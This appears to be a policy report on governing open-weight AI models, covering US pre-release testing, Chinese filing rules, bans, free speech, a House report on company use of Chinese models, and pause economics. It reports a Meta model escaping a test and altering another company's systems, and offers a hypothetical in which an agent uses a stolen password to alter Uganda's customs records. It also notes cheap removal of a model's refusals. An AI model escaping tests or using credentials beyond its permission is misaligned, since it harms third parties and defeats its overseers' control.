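The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026, is the official basis for the US review of frontier models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report, describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but under the order they come before the earlier release to partners.

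The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for publishing a model. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. That distinction came from the detailed framework that agencies wrote under the order and showed to companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

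Officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The exemption also covered American open models, but it may not have lasted long. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meeting were already considering extending the tests to open models. On 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House planned to test open models once they matched the best closed ones. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) describes this as reversing, or at least softening, the earlier position.

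The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell which version governs the reviews. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer might therefore be expected to follow testing rules that only its largest competitors have read.

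Secrecy also makes the results less useful abroad. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a ministry in Nairobi could read them before choosing a model. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

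### Should the review include open models?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing a model's weights should not excuse the developer from testing. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August framework, that version would not have been reviewed, even though Meta could never recall it after release.

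The NSA's test under the order measures how well a model can hack, which is useful to know even if users later remove every safeguard. A developer could use the result to decide whether to delay releasing the weights, and a hospital could use it to decide how quickly to install updates. This is a better answer to critics who say that testing an open model is pointless because its safeguards can be removed. MacCarthy answers them by arguing that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That is only partly convincing, since a provider can watch its fine-tuning customers and close their accounts.

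The objection about foreign publishers is harder to answer. The scheme relies on cooperation, and a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." If an American company delays its open model for a review and Moonshot does not, users may use Moonshot's instead.

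The government has good reason not to count on the review to control Chinese models, but that doesn't justify exempting Meta or Nvidia, which are within its reach. The government can also test Chinese models without their developers' consent, through hosted access or after the weights are released. Such a test can't bind a Chinese developer like Moonshot, but it can inform American cloud companies before they offer the model. I think the case for including open models in the review is stronger than the case for exempting them, provided the government publishes the rules and gives small developers a say in them.

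Since September, the administration has added commitments on what happens after release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and promised controls to stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. No Chinese developer was among these companies. Clayton's task force has separately told AI companies that they have a duty to report security incidents, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalty for failing to report them. The task force has until 1 February 2027 to recommend firmer measures.

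### Why Chinese filing duties stay in China

China requires a government review of AI models before they reach the public, while the United States has so far only asked companies to allow one. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that public-facing AI services must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before they launch. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, and products must display their filing numbers. The service provider is responsible for what the model produces, and the regulator can fine or suspend the provider.

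China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to file only if it offers a service to the public in China, so they exclude companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. Moonshot has to file before it opens K3 to users in Shanghai, but a Kenyan company that runs K3 for customers in Uganda does not. In the Kenyan company's case, China's regulator would have no customers to protect and no provider it could suspend.

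The Kenyan company also learns fairly little from a filing. Much of the assessment concerns political content, and a service can satisfy parts of it with filters that are separate from the weights. A model can therefore pass a strict national review and still reach foreign users without the filters, the staff who handle complaints or the regulator's power to close the service. It may, however, keep any refusals to discuss subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. The proposed export licences would apply at the border, but to a different set of models.

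### How a ban or a licence would work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. After more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, he denied wanting to ban them, according to the blog post *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es. MacCarthy also rejects a general ban, but wants the government to prohibit particular models that fail a safety test.

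MacCarthy proposes enforcing restrictions on an open-weight model through the companies that distribute and run it. The US government could order Hugging Face to remove the weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop running the model. Businesses would then avoid it, even if criminals could still find a copy. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which can work although some criminals still get guns. He acknowledges that hosts and users outside US jurisdiction are the main difficulty, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

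A ban would work best against the largest models, which are the most capable. Most people who want to use a large model such as K3 must rent machines from a company that a government can find, so a ban could make it much less available in the United States. But two people can share a laptop-sized model on a memory stick, so a ban would do little to stop the use of a smaller model that reaches the same ability a year or two later.

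A rule requiring a licence for each release would have to specify who can apply. An American developer could apply before publishing. Moonshot might not apply, and the duty would then fall on the first American company that wanted to host K3. That company could test the model, but it couldn't change how Moonshot trained it or answer questions about the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes tiers, with stricter tests for more open forms of release. It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model, so a foreign developer currently has none to follow.

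Disclosure rules are easier to enforce. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not they release the weights. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and by October no Chinese model had reached that threshold. A rule for deployers would apply more widely. If a bank had to name the model behind its chatbot, customers would know it came from DeepSeek without having to inspect configuration files, as people had to with Rakuten's model. The bank could comply without help from DeepSeek.

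### The free-speech question

American courts have not decided whether model weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Supporters of that view can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

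Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code. People don't read them to learn the developer's opinions, although researchers do study them to understand how a model works. A court could reasonably protect weights less than code and still object to a licensing requirement, because US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the government. A licensing office that could delay a model's release indefinitely, using a secret test, would probably fail that standard.

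Moonshot can't claim First Amendment rights for what it does in China. Its American users have a better argument, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. The government would probably cite the 2025 decision that upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale. The Court accepted that law mainly because the app could collect data on millions of Americans for China. A model downloaded to an American company's own machines doesn't have to send any data to China, so this reasoning doesn't apply well to it. The government would need evidence of another danger, such as the model's hacking ability.

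A president who tried to ban Chinese weights with emergency economic powers would also have to deal with Congress's exclusion of "informational materials" from those powers. Federal judges relied on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. Courts have also not decided whether weights are informational materials, so a ban passed by Congress would be legally safer.

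### What a US ban would do to countries that rely on these models

Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models and compares it to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices for Americans while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a US ban on hosting could stop a Kenyan company from running a Chinese model on the machines it rents, whereas a US tariff doesn't stop a Kenyan from buying a Chinese car.

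A ban meant to reduce Chinese influence would at first change little for a ministry that runs K3 on its own servers. A company that runs it on an American cloud would have to find another host, and anyone who gets new versions from Hugging Face would need another source. The obvious replacements are Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds for hosting and ModelScope for downloads. The ban could therefore make foreign users depend on Chinese companies for hosting as well as for the model, and give those companies access to network traffic and requests that they can't see today.

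Singapore, whose national model builds on Qwen, and the South Korean developers who adapt Chinese models could keep their existing versions, but they would find it harder to sell products based on them to American customers. A government in this position can reduce its risk fairly cheaply by keeping verified copies of the weights in its own country and testing at least one alternative model, but it can't replace the chips as easily.

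### One incident across four countries

Suppose the freight company in Nairobi moves K3 from Malaysia to rented machines at an American cloud company, and still runs OpenClaw on its office computer. An importer in Kampala asks why a container of medicine is delayed. Without instructions from anyone at the company, the agent finds a customs officer's password in an old email, logs in to Uganda's customs system and changes the container's status. It also corrupts the records of forty other shipments, and some of the medicine spoils before officials correct the records.

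Uganda can investigate because the damage and the customs system are there. Its officials would see logins from an internet address in Nairobi and ask the Kenyan police for help. Kenya can investigate the company directly. The FBI could become involved because of the American cloud, but it has little reason to lead because the victims and the operator are elsewhere. No European regulator has a role under the AI Act unless the agent was offered or its output was used in the EU. China can question Moonshot, but Moonshot knows nothing about the incident.

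The most useful logs are on two computers in Africa. The customs system should have a record of the logins and changes. The office computer in Nairobi should hold OpenClaw's record of the conversation, including the email, the model's request to log in and the command OpenClaw ran. If the company has deleted that record but had turned on logging on the rented machines in the United States, a copy of the model's inputs may remain there.

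Ugandan police would normally need their government to make a formal request to the United States for those files, and such requests often take months. The United States has agreements that let British and Australian police seek data directly from American companies, but it has none with Uganda. Investigators should first ask the cloud company to preserve the machines' contents, since a renter can erase a disk in seconds.

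Open weights do let the investigators run the same version of K3 with the same email and instructions, and see how often it tries the password. With a closed model, the developer might have changed or withdrawn the version involved by then.

**Who can switch it off?** The company can stop OpenClaw within seconds, and Uganda can cancel the stolen password. Among the suppliers, only the cloud company and Meta can still cut the agent off, much as they could when the model ran in Malaysia. If the operator were a criminal group that ignored complaints, the best place to stop the agent would be the American cloud company, although the group could then load K3 on machines in a country that doesn't answer Uganda's requests.

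Criminal charges against the freight company would be difficult because computer-crime laws usually punish people who mean to break in. The US order of June directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents for illegal access, but that also fits a deliberate attacker better than a careless business. A claim for compensation looks more promising. The importer could argue that the company gave an unsupervised agent access to old email and let it run commands without approval. Kenya has an arrangement for enforcing Ugandan judgments, so if the importer won in Kampala, it could seek to enforce the judgment in Nairobi.

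A lawsuit against Moonshot would be much harder. The importer would have to show that K3 was defective, that the defect caused the loss and that Moonshot was responsible for a copy someone else had set up. It would then have to find a court that could make Moonshot pay. The American cloud company would argue that it only rented out machines. That leaves the importer with the freight company, which had more control over the agent than the other two companies but may have less money.

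## How open release changes competition between companies and between states

The freight company in Nairobi paid Moonshot nothing for Kimi K3, yet developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies that publish weights expect to benefit in some other way. Their decision to publish affects competitors that still charge for their models, and governments that worry about whose models domestic companies use.

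### Why a company gives away an expensive model

A company that is behind has few paying customers to lose and can gain many users by giving its model away. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) quotes Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, who says the developer benefits from an ecosystem "it did not have to build entirely by itself". Outside engineers find faults, write software that runs the model faster and adapt it to new languages, and the developer can use some of that work in its next model. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026.

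Open weights also help a Chinese developer reach customers who would not send it their data. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen with service providers in the United States. Guests' messages therefore don't have to pass through Alibaba's servers.

The developer can still earn money by hosting the model, as Moonshot does with K3, because most users never run a large model themselves. Publishing a model may also help with hiring, since engineers can show what they built. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* describes idealists in the Chinese industry, who presumably prefer employers that publish their models. Hiring benefits alone are unlikely to justify the cost of a leading model.

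Some companies publish models to sell complements, which are products that people buy more of when something else gets cheaper. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing, so both gain when more people run AI models, whoever made them. If a chip company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, a model that cost 100 million dollars pays for itself once it leads to 200 million dollars of extra chip sales. Moonshot has no chip business, so it needs its hosted service or its investors to cover the cost.

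### Why it may stop

In April 2026, ChinaTalk argued that Chinese developers were turning to closed models because they needed revenue. Alibaba had just launched two Qwen models only as hosted services, and Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Gulf investors had put about 100 million dollars into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about 15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk expected developers to keep publishing smaller models, which help them find customers abroad, but did not expect this to pay for the largest data centres.

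This prediction has only partly come true. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published K3 and K3.1 Pro. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* took the continuing releases as a sign that Alibaba had acted for business reasons, not on government orders. But the financial problem remains, and Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether any of the companies' strategies for earning money from open models will work in the long term.

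Developers can also have less reason to publish their models as those models improve. A developer gives up little revenue by releasing the world's tenth-best model, but it could charge a high price for access to the best one.

Beijing might also stop a release. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, and concludes that China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

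*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted on 1 October that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable. The draft export controls came two weeks later, but they would grant automatic licences for open releases, and K3.1 Pro came out in November. So far, business reasons have kept more Chinese models closed than government orders have.

### How a free substitute limits what closed developers can charge

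A customer who can use an open model will pay extra for a closed one only if it does the job better. The most that a closed developer can charge this customer per task is roughly:

maximum closed price = open price + (difference in success rate × value of a success)

Suppose an open model costs 10 cents per task and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a closed model succeeds 90 percent of the time (these numbers are invented). If the task is sorting a complaint, and sorting it correctly is worth 2 dollars:

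0.10 + (0.10 × 2) = 0.30 dollars

If the task is repairing a payment system, and a successful repair is worth 1,000 dollars:

0.10 + (0.10 × 1,000) = 100.10 dollars

An open model therefore holds down prices much more for routine work than for difficult work. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, sends harder code review tasks to an American closed model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. DoorDash said this arrangement cost less and worked better than its earlier one.

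The price of an open model tends to fall towards the cost of running it, because any company with enough chips can offer the same weights without having to recover the cost of training. A closed developer has to recover that cost, and will have fewer tasks to recover it from if customers move their routine work to open models. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

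Press accounts often put the price difference at up to 30 times, a figure from a congressional report of November 2026. Uren (2026) explains that the figure compares prices per token for hosted access, and that the report did not evaluate companies' costs of running open models themselves. Prices per token can also exaggerate the saving. If the cheaper model needs three times as many tokens for the same task, a 30-fold gap shrinks to tenfold. Thirty-fold is also the top of the range, and the largest gaps probably involve Chinese models much cheaper than Moonshot's K3, which was priced at 15 dollars per million output tokens in July.

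Some American officials attribute the low prices to Chinese subsidies. Subsidies explain how developers pay for training better than they explain the price of access. Most of the seven providers that Willison found selling K3 on its first day charged the same price as Moonshot. If those providers get no Chinese subsidy, they have little reason to sell below cost for long.

### What two House committees found at three companies

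That congressional report came from the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, who published it on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor. They also received classified briefings. Bot Mutiny gives these details from the case studies:

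| Company | What it uses | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models for customer support | About 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and summaries of about 250,000 cases and calls |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot model as the base of Composer 2, its own main coding model | The base of its flagship model |
| DoorDash | Models from 25 Chinese families | At least 5,000 dollars of computing and serving costs per family |

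DoorDash's twenty-five families may represent as little as 125,000 dollars in spending, at the minimum of 5,000 dollars each, which is a small sum for a company of its size. DoorDash may have spent far more, but the number of families mostly shows how widely its engineers experimented.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be worse, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and put it into another product. Anysphere's case supports them on this point, since the public learned that its Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the model.

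The evidence on replacing models is less alarming, partly because it requires no physical work on equipment. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. Anysphere would probably find it harder, since it would have to repeat its own training on a new base model. It told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. SpaceX had bought the company in August for about 60 billion dollars.

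### How well the report supports its security claims

The chairmen's best evidence concerns hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. The report also estimates that removing most of the open model's refusals cost $4,400. Bot Mutiny reports that the refusal rate fell from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

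This evidence is a good reason for companies to improve their defences, but not for Airbnb to stop using Qwen, because attackers can download Z.ai's model either way. The chairmen also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. Their own example shows a five-month lag, which supports only a slightly shorter estimate.

The companies themselves could be harmed if a model behaves badly in particular circumstances. The report cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This matters more for a coding tool than for Airbnb's customer support, but such requests are probably rare in commercial programming. A company can test for the problem by sending the same request with and without the sensitive words.

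The chairmen claim more broadly that Chinese models may have problems that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and replies that any AI system might have hidden problems. He is right that the claim applies to American models too, although a hostile government could give a developer more reason to hide a flaw. The classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but the public can't assess it.

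In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says that companies will ignore security to save money. DoorDash's answers suggest that at least one company takes precautions, although it knew Congress was watching. It said it treats all model output as untrusted, checks model files for tampering and accepts only secure file formats.

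### What the chairmen recommend

The most ambitious of the report's twelve recommendations is a national programme to build better American open models. Uren reports that it would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and customers in the federal government. It would also let them train legally on the outputs of leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably object to that last part, because it would help American competitors in much the same way as they say distillation has helped Chinese ones.

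Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several recommendations to restrict Chinese models in the public sector: banning them from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and prohibiting the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Airbnb could still use Qwen for customer support under these rules, but the ban on contract work could affect private companies indirectly, since a software supplier might drop Chinese models everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

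The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research that found country-of-origin labels can hide which earlier models a model was built from. A useful list would therefore have to include every earlier model. If the list for Composer 2 named only Anysphere, a customer would learn nothing about Moonshot.

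The Trump administration is reportedly considering a less burdensome measure that would make companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use. Anysphere's plans suggest that political pressure can change what companies do without a ban, particularly when a company's owner does a lot of business with the government.

### The industry letter and its critics

On 24 July 2026, while the White House was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier and let more people find and fix flaws. The companies ask the government to pay for computing power and shared training data, avoid early restrictions and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

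The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is reasonable for defending against hacking, but the letter doesn't discuss biology, where defenders need much longer to respond. It also doesn't mention China, even though a possible ban on Chinese models prompted the dispute.

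Many signatories have a financial interest in the outcome. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia sell the machines that run open models, and DoorDash uses them. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both sell closed models. Supporters of open models often present them as a matter of national leadership, and the word "leadership" appears in the name of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Brookings warns that rules penalising open models at home would let other countries take the lead in them. But some signatories are not American, including Mistral of France, Siemens of Germany and Sakana AI of Japan. They may care more about having a choice of suppliers than about which country leads.

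Anthropic, which is not on the list, says it worries most that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. It argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether a model has open weights or whether American businesses use it, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. This is a good reason to focus on chips, and it weakens the case for stopping Airbnb from using Qwen. It applies less to criminals and small states, which can't train a leading model and depend on someone else's release. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the related question of whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only makes people look for it elsewhere.

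### What China might gain from use in factories

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to study the security effects of trade with China. *Two Loops*, a staff paper by Luong for the commission, describes two feedback loops. In the first, low prices attract users, whose work improves the models and so attracts more users. In the second, the paper argues, cheap open models help factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI, and their work then generates data that developers can use to improve the models. American companies might find this data hard to match, even if their models score higher on benchmarks.

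The second loop has a weakness, because a factory in Ohio that runs Qwen on its own machines keeps its data. Alibaba learns from it only if the factory shares the data or uses Alibaba's hosted service. The loop is more likely to work within China, where developers, cloud companies and manufacturers often work together and the government can encourage them to pool data. A hosted model could also gain industrial data this way, probably more directly, so openness helps mainly by making adoption cheaper. The paper's argument is a forecast, best tested by whether Chinese models improve faster at controlling robots than at tasks where industrial data is little help.

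### Countries that want to depend on neither power

Countries that build national models on foreign weights, such as Ukraine and Singapore, keep the version they have but depend on a foreign company for the next one. If a government loses access to new releases when its model is six months behind the best, that model will be eighteen months behind a year later.

In June, CNAS argued that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage over other countries. That leverage comes almost entirely from future releases, security fixes and hosted services. Homeland Security News Wire reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July. It warns that the organization could ration Chinese models as well as spread them.

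China's draft export controls made this risk more concrete. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, considers what the controls mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run and direct AI without a foreign government's permission. It describes the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights. The effects would be widespread because, as Transpacifica points out, Chinese developers make practically all of the up-to-date open language models.

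The cheapest way for governments to prepare is to keep their training examples and tests separate from any one model, so that engineers can repeat the fine-tuning on a different one. A ministry with 50,000 checked examples in Swahili can use them with Qwen, Gemma or a Mistral model. Training a national model from scratch gives more control, but it costs far more, and the country would still need foreign chips. Several governments could share that cost, but they would then depend on one another.

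### Does openness itself speed adoption?

Companies usually adopt open models for several reasons at once. In its July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee listed capability, cost, customisation and independence from a few closed suppliers. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen for being fast and cheap, though a closed model could also be both.

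To isolate the effect of openness, researchers could study a model that starts as a hosted service and becomes open later at the same price:

effect of opening = change in use of the opened model − change in use of a similar model that stays closed

As a hypothetical example, if use of the opened model rises from 10 to 25 billion tokens a day while use of a similar closed model rises from 10 to 16 billion, opening the weights would account for about 9 billion of the 15 billion increase. The open model's total has to include usage at every company that hosts it, and it still misses usage on private copies.

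Kimi K3 comes close to this experiment, because its quality did not change when Moonshot published the weights, and most hosts charged the same price. Releasing the weights clearly increased supply, since Moonshot had been turning customers away. But nobody has published a comparison of total use before and after the release, which also brought publicity. A developer with plenty of chips might have gained much less.

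The case studies provide some evidence too. Anysphere needed a model that it could retrain extensively and keep, which ordinary hosted access does not allow at any price. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Openness itself mattered for these uses, but we can't determine from the companies' statements how much sooner they adopted AI because of it.

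Other evidence shows that openness is not enough to win users. Uren writes that the open models from the American companies Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines are not as good as the Chinese ones. The House report says the best American open model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. ByteDance's closed chatbot Doubao became far more popular in China than OpenClaw. Openness probably speeds adoption among companies that want to alter a model or keep their data private, but has much less effect on people who just want a good, cheap chatbot.

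### What open followers do to an agreement to slow down

Some AI leaders want companies to slow development so that safety work can catch up. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody gave her a clear answer, but their policies suggested they wanted the largest lead possible.

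How much a pause would cost the leaders depends on how far the followers' progress relies on them. Suppose the followers are six months behind, and a fraction *d* of their progress comes from the leaders' new models. During a pause they lose that part, so after *t* months:

gap in months = 6 − (1 − *d*) × *t*

| Progress that depends on the leaders | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | When followers draw level |
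|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level | Followers 6 months ahead | Month 6 |
| 25% | 1.5 months behind | Followers 3 months ahead | Month 8 |
| 50% | 3 months behind | Level | Month 12 |
| 75% | 4.5 months behind | 3 months behind | After the pause |
| All | 6 months behind | 6 months behind | Never |

If the leaders pause for twelve months and the followers keep their full pace, the followers catch up after six months and end the pause six months ahead. If the followers' progress depends entirely on the leaders, the leaders keep their entire lead. The formula probably overestimates how quickly dependent followers would slow down, because the leaders' existing models would still be available. A Chinese developer could keep distilling those models during the pause and slow down only as it approached their level.

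There is good evidence for some dependence. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag stayed at three to four months from 2023 to early 2026. One would expect such a steady gap if followers learn from each new leading model, though shared research could also explain it. Testifying to Congress in April, Yusuf Mahmood linked much of China's success to a state-backed campaign to take American technology. By November, after American companies made distillation harder, the best Chinese model had fallen further behind on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Tom's Hardware.

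But the loss of rented chips and a change in the index's tests could also explain this, and a US pause would not take away any more chips. Chinese developers also make their own progress. K3 briefly ranked above Claude Fable 5 at designing web pages and apps, which copying alone would not easily explain.

The evidence therefore favours partial dependence, in which followers would slow down but keep improving if the leaders paused. The middle rows of the table seem more likely than the top or bottom one, though nobody has measured *d*. A three-month pause would leave the leaders ahead even if followers kept their full pace. If only American companies paused for twelve months, they could easily lose the lead.

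Chinese participation would make a longer pause much safer for the American companies. The proposed export licences might give Beijing a way to delay open releases, but they would not stop a company from training a model and using it within China. An agreement would need to cover training as well, probably by monitoring large data centres. It would also have to cover people who continue training a model that is already public. Inspectors could look for the thousands of chips that large projects of that kind still need, but they could easily miss small projects.

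Open followers also put commercial pressure on companies that pause. In the earlier price example, a closed developer could charge up to 30 cents for sorting a complaint because its model succeeded more often. If an open model caught up during the pause, the developer could charge at most 10 cents, and its investors would have a strong reason to want the pause to end.
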